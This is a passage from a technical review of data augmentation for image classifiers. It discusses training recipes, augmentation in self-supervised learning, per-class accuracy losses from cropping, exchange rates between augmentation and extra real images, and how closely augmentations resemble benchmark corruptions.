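| Dropout | −0.3 | 80.7 |
| Weaker weight decay | +1.5 | 82.2 |
| Two changes to the architecture | +1.2 | 83.4 |

(Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct label slightly less than full probability.)

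The training recipe accounts for about three quarters of the improvement and the architecture for the rest. RandAugment added only 0.4 points, but the steps interact, so its measured gain depends on the order in which they were added. Training for 350 epochs lowered accuracy without the regularisers and augmentation to prevent overfitting. Weakening the weight decay helped because the other methods were already providing much of the regularisation. Bello and colleagues cite evidence that augmentation alone shrinks a network's weights, which fits the result that adding noise to the inputs acts as a penalty on large weights.

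A smaller experiment in the same paper compares the recipe directly with model size. These accuracies come from images held back from the training set:

| | Without the regularisers | With RandAugment and label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.5 | 85.2 |

The two methods added 2.7 points to each network, and the larger network was 2.8 points better with or without them. The improved ResNet-50 was therefore about as accurate as a plain ResNet-200, which is four times as deep. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of size, because ResNet-200 also received larger images (256 pixels against 224). It also overstates the benefit of augmentation, since some of the 2.7 points surely came from label smoothing.

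Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept the ResNet architecture exactly as it was and changed only the recipe. Their version includes RandAugment, mixup and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another and uses both labels. It also has a different loss and a different optimiser, the rule for updating the parameters. They tuned it on ResNet-50 and then applied it unchanged to other sizes:

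| Network | Original recipe | New recipe, 600 epochs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 80.4 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 81.5 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 3.7 |

ResNet-50 trained with the new recipe beat the old ResNet-152 by 2.1 points with fewer than half its parameters. Part of the gain came from longer training, which took 110 hours on four graphics processors. A 100-epoch version took 15 hours and reached 78.1 per cent, two points above the original recipe, which ran for 90 epochs.

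The smallest network gained least, and the 100-epoch recipe lowered its accuracy to 68.2 per cent. AugReg similarly harmed small transformers. ResNet-152 instead benefited from stronger augmentation and regularisation, which raised its accuracy after 300 epochs from 81.8 to 82.4 per cent. The table therefore understates the accuracy that the larger network could reach with its own recipe.

Wightman and colleagues did not report a run without augmentation, so their results don't show its total effect. Weakening or strengthening some of the augmentations lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points, while reducing the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) from 0.005 to 0.002 lowered it by 1.6 points. When a paper credits its augmentation with a gain of that size, the comparison is good evidence only if the baseline's learning rate was equally well chosen.

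They also trained the same ResNet-50 100 times with different random seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the images. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points, and the best run was almost half a point above the worst. Some of the smaller steps in Bello and colleagues' table could be due to chance, because each result averages only two runs.

Using one recipe for every network does not guarantee a fair comparison. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, and trained both networks with both:

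| Network | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

Each network came out ahead when trained with its own recipe. An experiment that changes the model but keeps the augmentation fixed may therefore be unfair, because the augmentation may suit one model better. Tuning the augmentation separately for each model would be fairer but would take far more compute.

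On ImageNetV2, the new recipe seems to have moved networks along the usual trend line. Recht and colleagues' fitted line predicts accuracies of 59.2 per cent for ResNet-18, 69.0 for ResNet-50 and 70.8 for ResNet-152. The networks scored 59.4, 68.7 and 70.6. Both the recipe and the extra layers therefore raised accuracy on the shifted images without adding effective robustness.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. The 4.3-point lead of Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50 shrank to between zero and 0.7 points after fine-tuning on five other datasets. In Bello and colleagues' tests, a better training recipe raised ResNet-152's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 85.5 to 88.1 per cent and its score for outlining objects in photographs from 70.0 to 78.2. The studies used different recipes and fine-tuning methods, and neither isolated the effect of augmentation on transfer.

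Compute is also hard to compare across architectures. Bello and colleagues' 350-layer ResNet and EfficientNet-B6 both reached 84.0 per cent accuracy. The ResNet had 3.8 times as many parameters and needed 1.8 times as many arithmetic operations per image, but each training step was 2.7 times faster on Google's chips. EfficientNet's operations move more data in and out of memory, which takes time that an operation count doesn't include.

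More operations also did not reliably improve accuracy. Among small ResNets, the error rate fell as a power of the operations per image, but this pattern did not hold for large ones. In 350-epoch runs, widening a network sometimes made it overfit and lose accuracy despite stronger regularisation. Adding layers worked better, probably because it adds fewer parameters. In 10-epoch runs, there was little time to overfit, and widening worked better.

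### Training without labels

Self-supervised training uses no labels. One common family of methods makes two altered views of each photograph and trains the network to give both the same representation, a list of numbers describing the image. Augmentation also helps define the task in these methods. If the views differ in colour, for example, the network has to learn a representation that doesn't depend on colour.

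For this reason, many researchers thought that such methods depended on hand-designed augmentations. Two of the best known, SimCLR and BYOL, had lost 27.6 and 13.1 points of ImageNet accuracy when the views differed only in how the program had cropped and resized them. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, repeated the test with the newer method DINOv2 on up to 142 million images. They trained only a simple linear classifier on top of each finished network, so the scores mostly reflect the quality of its representations:

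| Setting | How the views of one image differ | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on plant and animal species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Crop, size, colour, blur and flips | 84.4 | 73.6 |
| Shared | Crop and size; all views get the same colour changes, blur and flips | 84.0 | 73.6 |
| Crop and resize | Crop and size | 83.5 | 71.1 |
| Crop | Crop only | 83.4 | 71.4 |

For a large transformer trained on all 142 million images, removing every hand-designed augmentation lowered the score by one point on ImageNet and by about two points on species classification.

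The "shared" setting separates the two effects of augmentation. It still gives the network many versions of each image, but no longer trains it to match views with different colours. On ImageNet-1k, this lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, while removing the colour changes, blur and flips lowered it much more, although neither setting directly trains the network to ignore them. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by multiplying the number of training examples, as in supervised training. Geiping and colleagues' results with flip-invariant networks are consistent with this, since random flips helped more than built-in invariance on small datasets.

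Extra images could therefore replace most of the augmentation, but longer training could not. On ImageNet-1k, networks trained without colour changes, blur and flips got worse with longer training, probably because they overfitted. Larger networks also lost more accuracy without these augmentations, from 0.6 points for the smaller transformers to 1.5 for the largest.

Poor tuning may partly explain the earlier results. When DINOv2 was trained on ImageNet-1k with only crops and resizing, it scored 49.6 per cent with settings chosen for long runs on large datasets and 78.7 per cent with settings chosen for ImageNet-1k. Testing only the first settings would have made hand-designed augmentation seem essential.

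Augmentation beyond cropping reduced accuracy on some kinds of image. Networks trained with crops alone did better than the original on five of six satellite and medical datasets and 4.8 points better on traffic signs, but 3.2 points worse on company logos.

Readers can easily take the paper's title too literally, because every network still trained on random crops, usually with parts of the image hidden as well. In the simplest setting, the views differed only in their crops and hidden parts. The experiments also cover only one method, and a small gap remained even in the longest runs. At the other extreme, *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) reports that a network's early layers could learn to detect simple patterns from a single, heavily augmented photograph. The deeper layers remained worse than those of a network trained with labels, and large unlabelled datasets closed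 only a little of that gap.

### Classes that lose accuracy

All these scores are averages over many classes, and an augmentation can raise the average while lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50s on random crops of varying strength. The mildest setting kept the whole photograph, and the strongest, which is the usual default, allowed crops as small as 8 per cent of it. Average accuracy rose as the cropping got stronger, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68 to 46 per cent and on "academic gown" from 62 to 40.

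Cropping hurt few classes. A statistical test at 99 per cent confidence found that it failed to help 26 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (2.6 per cent), when chance alone should produce at most about 10. The figure was 0.7 per cent for a vision transformer and zero for a small ConvNeXt. Earlier, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found 17 classes that random crops hurt in most comparisons between training runs, including "cassette player", which lost 22 points.

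Weight decay, which makes no assumptions about the images, can also cause this problem. For ResNet-50, the problem appeared in 15.3 per cent of classes in the same test.

The losses can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze their trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to identify 10,000 species of plants and animals. Accuracy on one species fell from 70 to 30 per cent when the original training had used random crops. An engineer who chose a pretrained network by its average score would not see this drop.

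Balestriero and colleagues point out that a crop may preserve the label for one class and destroy it for another. When they stopped cropping the classes that lose accuracy, those classes still got worse. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, attribute this to cropped images from other classes. For example, a tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not remove these misleading car crops.

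Some of the losses are not real mistakes. ImageNet accepts only one label per image, yet some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored their networks with a newer set of labels that accepts any plausible answer. The number of classes that lost more than four points to strong cropping fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. "Barn spider" had dropped from 63 to 47 per cent under the original labels, but under the new ones it did best with the strongest cropping. (They measured each loss from the crop strength that suited the class best, so random variation probably inflates both counts.)

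They then sorted the confusions among the most affected classes:

- 53 per cent were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok.
- 21 per cent were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard.
- 16 per cent were between classes with nearly the same meaning.
- 10 per cent were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

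With better labels, most confusions between near-synonyms no longer count as errors, but a network is still wrong if it classifies a mortarboard shown by itself as "academic gown" or a towel as a pillow.

Their remedy is to change the cropping of the classes that attract wrong answers, such as "car". They picked the 50 classes whose false positives (images wrongly given that label) had risen most under strong cropping. For each one, they chose the crop strength that gave the fewest false positives and missed images combined. The other 950 classes kept the default:

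| Cropping | All classes | The 50 most harmed classes | The other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The adjustment recovered nearly half of the accuracy that the harmed classes lose to strong cropping, and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. It also worked on a small vision transformer, where adjusting only ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3 to 55.5 per cent. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the team apparently chose the classes and crop strengths using the same validation images they used to measure accuracy.

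*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tests another remedy on five datasets and reports that it reduces the extra variation in accuracy between classes that augmentation causes. For engineers who don't want to change their training method, Kirichenko and colleagues suggest training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks class by class.

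## Converting augmentation into a number of real images

Steiner and colleagues found that augmentation and regularisation could substitute for having ten times as many images, but they compared only two datasets, so their result does not show how much the same augmentation would help on a dataset of half or twice the size. Geiping and colleagues studied this with many subsets of CINIC-10. They expressed the benefit of each augmentation as an exchange rate, the amount of real data that a network trained without augmentation would need to match one trained with it.

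### From two learning curves to one number

A learning curve shows how accuracy rises with the number of training images. To draw one for networks trained without augmentation, the team trained ResNet-18s on subsets of 13 sizes, from 1,000 to 192,000 images. Each run used a new random subset, and the main results are averages over at least five runs. Every run took 60,000 steps with 128 images per step, so networks trained on more images did not get more compute.

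The team trained networks with each augmentation in the same way, then fitted a curve to each set of results:

f(x) = ax^(−c) + b.

Here x is the number of training images, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the measurements. When a is negative and c is positive, accuracy rises quickly, then flattens as it approaches b.

Let f_ref be the curve without augmentation and f_aug the curve with it. At dataset size x, the augmentation is worth

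f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

extra images. The inverse function f_ref⁻¹ takes an accuracy and gives the number of images with which an unaugmented network would reach it.

The paper prints constants for a slightly different formula that also fits the unaugmented results well and is easy to invert:

f_ref(x) = 0.8666 − 10,799 ÷ (x + 17,236).

With 48,000 images, this gives an accuracy of 70.1 per cent. Suppose that some augmentation raises accuracy on the same 48,000 images to 78 per cent. An unaugmented network would reach 78 per cent with

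10,799 ÷ (0.8666 − 0.78) − 17,236 ≈ 107,500 images.

The augmentation is therefore worth about 59,500 extra images. Dividing 107,500 by 48,000 expresses the same result as a multiple of the base set, 2.24. A multiple of 1 means the augmentation has no effect, and a multiple below 1 means it does harm.

The paper's figures show the number of extra images, while its tables show multiples of the base number, and the two don't always agree. For TrivialAug combined with flips and crops, the figure shows about 100,000 extra images at a base of 50,000, which is a multiple of 3, but the table gives 4.00 at a base of 48,000. The figures take both accuracies from fitted curves, while the tables use the measured accuracies and draw straight lines between the reference results. On the example curve, multiples of 3 and 4 differ by only about 1.5 points of accuracy, so a small difference in method can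 greatly change the number of images.

### The same augmentations on three test sets

The team tested the networks on held-out CINIC-10 images, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR-10 looks much like CINIC-10, but its builders processed the images differently, so it has a slight shift. CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images, here at the middle level of severity. These are the multiples for 48,000 base images with new random augmentation in every epoch:

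| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Vertical flips | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No finite rate |
| AugMix | 1.14 | 3.31 | No finite rate |
| TrivialAug | 2.12 | 4.78* | No finite rate |
| TrivialAug, flips and crops | 4.00* | 7.60* | No finite rate |

(An asterisk marks a value beyond the range of the reference results, and "no finite rate" means that the fitted unaugmented curve never reaches the augmented network's accuracy.)

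On CINIC-10, a network trained on 48,000 images with horizontal flips is as accurate as one trained on about 90,000 images without augmentation. With blur, it is only as accurate as one trained on 36,000. On the corrupted images, the network trained with flips is only as accurate as an unaugmented one trained on 30,000 images, while blur improves accuracy more than any number of extra real images would.

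The reversal happens because the exchange rate depends on both how much the augmentation helps and how much extra photographs would have helped. On CINIC-10, new photographs are the best possible training material because they come from the same source as the test images. Blurred copies are a poor substitute because they have less detail than the test images. On CIFAR-10-C, more clean photographs do little to prepare a network for noise and blur, so the unaugmented curve is nearly flat. Training on blurred copies does prepare it, and even a modest gain can lift accuracy above every point on that curve.

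This doesn't explain why flips do harm on CIFAR-10-C, where mirrored images should at worst be useless. Geiping and colleagues report the harm but give no cause.

The 0.25 for flips and crops is also doubtful. When the team gave the network between one and 32 fixed versions of each image instead of new random ones, the multiple was between 0.63 and 0.86. For VGG-11, an older convolutional network, the paper reports a multiple for flips and crops on CINIC-10 of 1.01 with new random versions and 3.11 with 32 fixed ones, a gap too large to be plausible. Flips and crops together probably do some harm on corrupted images, but less than the table suggests.

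Adding a fixed mirror image of every photograph in CINIC-10 helped as much as having 1.89 times as many real photographs, so each mirrored copy was worth almost nine tenths of a new photograph. An upside-down copy was worth three tenths. With TrivialAug alone, four fixed versions of every image were worth only 1.23 times the original set.

### Larger datasets

TrivialAug with flips and crops is most valuable at about 50,000 base images, after which its value declines faster than that of any milder augmentation. Horizontal flips are worth fewer images at first, but Geiping and colleagues' curves show them helping up to about 350,000 base images. The team attributes the difference to TrivialAug's greater diversity and lower consistency.

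This fits the theory of bias and variance, which predicts that less realistic augmentations lose their value on large datasets. The figure of 350,000 is an extrapolation, since the largest training set had 192,000 images.

The fixed number of steps may exaggerate the decline. In 60,000 steps, a network makes 160 passes over 48,000 images but only 40 over 192,000. Strong augmentation usually needs long training to be effective, so the networks with the most images may have stopped too early to benefit fully from it. When the team varied the number of steps for TrivialAug, the shape of the curve stayed the same but the number of extra images changed. In a separate test with 48,000 images and four times as many steps, AutoAugment's multiple rose from 1.63 to 1.77, and blur's fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

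Under a large distribution shift, the number of real images needed to match augmentation can rise with dataset size until no number is enough. For TrivialAug with flips and crops on CIFAR-10-C, the number grows without limit as the dataset approaches about 3,000 base images, and no finite number exists beyond that size.

### Wider networks and other architectures

To study model size, the team varied the width of ResNet-18, which changes the number of parameters but not the number of layers. The narrowest version had about 45,000 parameters, the usual one 11 million and the widest 179 million. They compared each network trained with augmentation to one of the same width trained without it. As width increased, TrivialAug was worth more images and still helped on larger datasets.

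A wide network can memorise a small dataset more easily than a narrow one, so it probably gains more from varied copies of its images. Augmentation and extra parameters therefore seem to work better together than as substitutes.

The effect depends on the augmentation. These are multiples for 48,000 images, tested on CINIC-10:

| Network | Horizontal flips | TrivialAug, flips and crops |
|---|---|---|
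| ResNet-8, about 78,000 parameters | 1.91 | 2.52 |
| ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters | 1.88 | 4.00* |
| VGG-11 | 1.89 | 4.00* |

Flips are worth almost the same number of real images for all three networks. The stronger policy is worth far fewer for the smallest network than for the other two, possibly because the smallest lacks the capacity to learn from such varied images.

The convolutional networks ResNet, VGG and PyramidNet had similar rates. ConvMixer, a simple network that mixes information between image patches, gained a lot from TrivialAug, and the Swin transformer gained little. Geiping and colleagues suggest that Swin needs augmentation less because its designers built in more assumptions about images. But their Swin reached only 77.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 even with augmentation, compared with 94.6 for ConvMixer and 94.8 for ResNet-18. All the networks used the same training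 settings, which may have suited Swin badly, so the experiment is weak evidence about transformers in general.

### Flips on handwritten digits

Exchange rates also show how much harm flips do on images of digits, where a mirrored image may no longer match its label. With 48,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, random horizontal flips had a multiple of 0.40, so the network did no better than one trained without augmentation on about 19,000 images. Training for four times as many steps increased the harm, lowering the multiple to 0.25, or 12,000 images.

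One unsuitable transformation can also make an otherwise harmless policy harmful. Adding flips and crops to TrivialAug lowered its multiple on MNIST from 1.16 to 0.21. The flips are probably responsible, since crops alone did no harm in any of the team's runs on digits.

### What the rate depends on

The reference networks use no augmentation, not even the flips and crops that most engineers apply routinely. An engineer who already uses both would gain far less from a new policy than its multiple suggests. On CINIC-10, flips and crops have a multiple of 3.79, and adding AugMix changes it to 3.74, so by this measure AugMix adds nothing for that engineer on clean images. On CIFAR-10, adding AugMix raises the multiple from 1.94 to an extrapolated 9.01, although the 1.94 may be too low. The fair reference for a new policy would be a learning curve for networks trained with flips and crops.

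The best augmentation also depends on the type of label. In *Equally Critical*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained some networks with ordinary labels and others with "soft" labels, which are the probabilities that an already trained network gives to each class. Random resized crops worked best with ordinary labels, and methods that mix images, such as mixup, worked best with soft ones. Geiping and colleagues used ordinary labels and left out mixing methods, so their rates may not hold for networks trained on soft labels.

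A multiple of exactly 4.00 is best read as "about as good as the largest reference set, or better". That set has 192,000 images, which is four times 48,000, and the value 4.00 appears repeatedly in the tables for different policies, networks and test sets. Policies that share this value may differ in accuracy. The problem is worse on CIFAR-100, because the whole training set has only 50,000 images and every multiple above 1.04 is an extrapolation.

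"No finite rate" is a statement about a fitted curve. The formula in the worked example levels off at 86.7 per cent, so an augmented network with 87 per cent accuracy on CINIC-10 would have no finite rate. But the team's search for formulas also produced

f_ref(x) = x^0.06128 − 1.2693,

which has no upper limit. On this curve, 87 per cent corresponds to about 245,000 images. The second formula cannot be right for large datasets, because it passes 100 per cent at about 640,000 images. Still, both came from the same measurements, and one turns an infinite value into a multiple of five.

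Geiping and colleagues recalculated their rates with several formulas and found broadly the same trends, although the value of one augmentation, changes of perspective, shifted. Their comparisons between augmentations are therefore better supported than any single number. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns more generally that the mathematical form of such scaling laws may result from overly constrained fits.

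The level at which a curve flattens is especially hard to measure. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, resampled one network's results at four dataset sizes and fitted a new curve, repeating this 100 times. The curves predicted accuracy well at four times the largest of these sizes, but the error rate at which they levelled off varied widely. By that standard, Geiping and colleagues' multiples of 5 or 8 are reasonable extrapolations, since they correspond to at most about twice the largest reference set. But whether a rate is finite depends on the level at which the curve flattens, which is its least certain part.

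Rates are also unstable wherever the reference curve is almost flat. On CIFAR-10-C, random colour changes had a multiple of 3.08 with 32 fixed versions of each image, 191 with two, and no finite rate with four. This can happen without distribution shift too. On MNIST, random crops had a multiple of 1.17 with eight fixed versions and no finite rate with four or sixteen. Nearly every network is almost perfect on MNIST, so a few digits probably decided the outcome.

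Even where the curve is reliable, it applies only to extra photographs from CINIC-10. Photographs from another source, including some taken with shaky or noisy cameras, might raise accuracy on CIFAR-10-C far more, much as Instagram images did on ImageNet-R.

Geiping and colleagues checked their method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using fixed central crops, random crops with flips, and random crops with flips plus TrivialAug. The same kind of curve fitted the results closely. But they measured only clean accuracy, so the check does not show whether augmentation helps as much as unlimited data would on ImageNet-C or on any natural shift. They also had no reference networks trained on more data than ImageNet. They would have preferred to use ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M for these, but that would have needed far more compute.

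### Other studies of learning curves

Hoiem and colleagues had already fitted learning curves with and without augmentation, using Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on 25 to 1,600 photographs per class. At every training set size, random crops and flips had about the same effect as training on 1.8 times as many photographs. They concluded that augmentation multiplies the value of each example by a constant.

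A constant multiple would mean that the number of extra images grows in proportion to the dataset, which contradicts the decline on CINIC-10. But the two studies cover different ranges of dataset size. CINIC-10 has ten classes, so 1,600 images per class would be a dataset of 16,000, well below the size at which even TrivialAug's gain starts to decline. The multiple could be nearly constant on small datasets and fall on large ones. Pretraining may also change the result.

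The evidence for a constant isn't exact either. Hoiem and colleagues write the error rate as α + ηn^γ, where n is the number of images, and measure "data-reliance", which is how much the error would rise with a quarter of the data. If γ is −0.5, the value theory usually predicts, multiplying the data by 1.8 should reduce data-reliance by about a quarter. They report little or no change in data-reliance with augmentation, so 1.8 is at best a rough average.

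Their curves also allow a comparison with pretraining and network depth. Pretraining greatly reduced data-reliance, so it helped most when there were few images, and its advantage might vanish with enough images. Deeper networks made fewer errors without relying more on data, which contradicts the traditional advice to use small networks for small datasets.

Several newer studies measure the benefit of augmentation at different dataset sizes but report it in points of accuracy. Butterworth and Spindler (2026), in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*, trained a small EfficientNet to answer ten questions about the shapes of galaxies. They tested each of six augmentation settings at four dataset sizes, from 10 per cent to 100 per cent of about 180,000 images. The setting with the least augmentation, which only cropped the images, was almost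 always the worst. On one question, about how tightly a galaxy's spiral arms are wound, the gap between settings shrank from over ten points on the smallest dataset to a few points on the largest. The choice of transformations made little difference.

*PhaseCLIP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for satellite and aerial images, using 1 to 32 labelled images per class. On nearly every dataset, the gain from augmentation was largest with the fewest images. The exception was the hardest dataset, which also had the most classes. There, augmentation still added 1.6 to 5.4 points at 16 and 32 images per class.

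The gain in points from an augmentation can shrink as the dataset grows even if the augmentation is always worth the same multiple of the data, because extra real images also help less on a large dataset. On the CINIC-10 curve from the worked example, an augmentation worth 1.8 times the data at every size would add 9.0 points with 10,000 images but only 3.7 with 100,000. The galaxy and satellite results are consistent with either a constant or a falling multiple. Determining which is correct requires a comparison with unaugmented networks trained on more data.

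Butterworth and Spindler argue that a network of fixed size reaches a limit that neither more data nor augmentation can raise. When they went from half the dataset to all of it, accuracy leveled off on some questions but kept rising on others, such as the number of spiral arms. They trained only one network for each combination, so this is weak evidence for a general limit.

Their training times are more useful. They stopped each run after eight epochs without improvement, and augmented networks often took two or three times as many epochs to reach that point. On the full dataset, training took 7 hours 42 minutes with the standard augmentation and 2 hours 51 minutes with cropping alone, and the standard augmentation was only slightly more accurate. An exchange rate measured with a fixed number of steps leaves out this extra training time.

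### Repeated images and fresh ones

The number of passes over the data affects the exchange rate because a network trained without augmentation gets identical images on every pass. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) defines a similar rate for plain repetition, which is how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match several passes over the original. An earlier study of language models had found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh data. The 2025 paper's analysis of linear regression, supported by tests on language models, shows that the number of passes for which this holds depends on the size and distribution of the dataset.

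In the CINIC-10 experiments, the unaugmented network trained on the same 48,000 images 160 times, and it probably learned little from the later passes. Part of an augmentation's benefit must come from making those passes useful. In a much shorter run, the same augmentation could help less or even do harm, as augmentation did for the smaller vision transformers trained for only 30 passes over ImageNet-21k.

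*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) shows this effect clearly, though for networks that predict the forces on atoms. The experiment trained for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of the data. Without augmentation, the loss followed the usual power law in compute at first, but departed from it late in training. With augmentation, the loss followed the same law as in a single pass over fresh data. Taken at face value, this result means that augmentation made the small dataset as good as one 100 times its size.

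Such a high rate is unlikely for photographs. The laws of physics are the same in every direction, so a rotated molecule is as valid an example as the original. Few changes to a photograph are as safe, as the upside-down copies on CINIC-10 show. Even for atoms, networks with the symmetry built in did better than networks trained on augmented data, and the gap grew with more compute.

*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of repeating images from the effect of dataset size in networks trained on images without labels. On seven collections, including ImageNet, it varies the number of different images at fixed compute, then varies compute with a fixed number of images. It fits four kinds of scaling law only to runs that process up to 50 million images, and measures how well each predicts the larger runs. A similar test on labelled data, with and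 without augmentation, would show how far exchange rates can be trusted beyond the largest reference set.

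## Whether the gains come from training images that resemble the test

On the CINIC-10 curves, training on blurred copies improved accuracy on corrupted test images more than any number of clean photographs would have. The network may have learned to handle corrupted images in general, or the blurred copies may just have resembled the test images. Similarly, a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images may classify sketches well because it has learned what objects look like in any style, or because the web contains many sketches. The question still matters for augmentation, which *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls "a dominant direction" in work on corruption robustness.

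### Measuring how close an augmentation comes to a corruption

Researchers who test on ImageNet-C usually remove its 15 corruptions from their augmentations so that the test images are unfamiliar to the network. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution can fail. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one basic transformation at a time, overlaying several transformed copies of each image as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training images had. Networks trained with geometric transformations did much better than the baseline, while those trained with colour changes did not. The likely reason is that overlaid copies of a picture, each slightly shifted, look much like motion blur.

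To measure such resemblances, the team took a network trained with only routine augmentation and used the signals in its last hidden layer, g(x), as a description of image x. They described a transformation t by how much it changes those signals on average:

f(t) = average over images x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)].

The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

d = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

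where a runs over 100,000 random draws from the augmentation scheme, and c over 100 random draws of the corruption.

The formula uses the closest draw because a network can learn from rare examples. Suppose f has two coordinates and a corruption is at (4, 0). If a scheme produces (0, 4) in 999 draws and (4, 1) in one, the average of its draws is about 5.7 from the corruption, but the closest draw is 1 away. Mintun and colleagues tested this by training on a mixture of impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) and motion blur. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero.

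They then built 512 augmentation schemes from every combination of nine basic transformations and trained a network with each. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. They suggest that brightness varies too much between ordinary images for the measure to capture it.

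A correlation across schemes could have other causes, so another of their experiments is more convincing. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on only the nearest or only the farthest. About 100 of the nearest were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, which normally uses around 5 million different transformations. Training on the nearest improved results by only about one point, though, while training on the farthest worsened them by about five. Including many irrelevant transformations therefore does little harm, as long as some relevant ones remain.

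### Corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the existing benchmark. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from that benchmark, first for CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10-C-bar) and then for ImageNet (ImageNet-C-bar). The ImageNet version includes a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, bright sparkles, and distortion like that of light passing through water. The team adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors as on the old set, and fixed the selection before checking how any augmentation performed.

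These are plain error rates for ResNet-50, with the last two columns showing the improvement over the baseline:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
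| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation helped less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, kept only an eighth of its gain. AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of theirs, probably because they produce a wider range of distortions and so resemble more of the corruptions. On CIFAR-10, AugMix cut the error from 27.0 to 11.1 per cent on the old corruptions and from 27.1 to 16.0 per cent on the new ones.

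The averages also depend heavily on a few corruptions. Without the checkerboard and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would almost match the baseline, at 57.3 and 57.2 per cent compared with 57.4. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on one repeating pattern by 31 points, but cut the error on dark sparkles by only about two.

Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram had 38.1 per cent error on ImageNet-C and 39.2 per cent on the new set, and three of the other four had lower error on the new set. The choice of test set can therefore change how the methods rank. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50 with both augmentations had 41.0 per cent error, compared with 44.4 per cent for a ResNeSt-50, a newer design of similar depth. On the new set, the ResNet-50 had the higher error, at 48.3 per cent compared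 with 41.6 per cent.

The claim that augmentation outperforms a thousand times more labelled data is based on a ResNeXt-101 tested on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues did not test that augmented network on their new corruptions. If its performance dropped as much as the ResNet-50's did, it would lose most of its lead over the Instagram network.

Style transfer fits the theory poorly. It lost two thirds of its gain on the new set, although stylised photographs don't look much like any corruption in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that style transfer mainly alters fine texture, so it helps with fine-grained corruptions, and the new set has fewer of these. Their distance measure does not cover methods of this kind.

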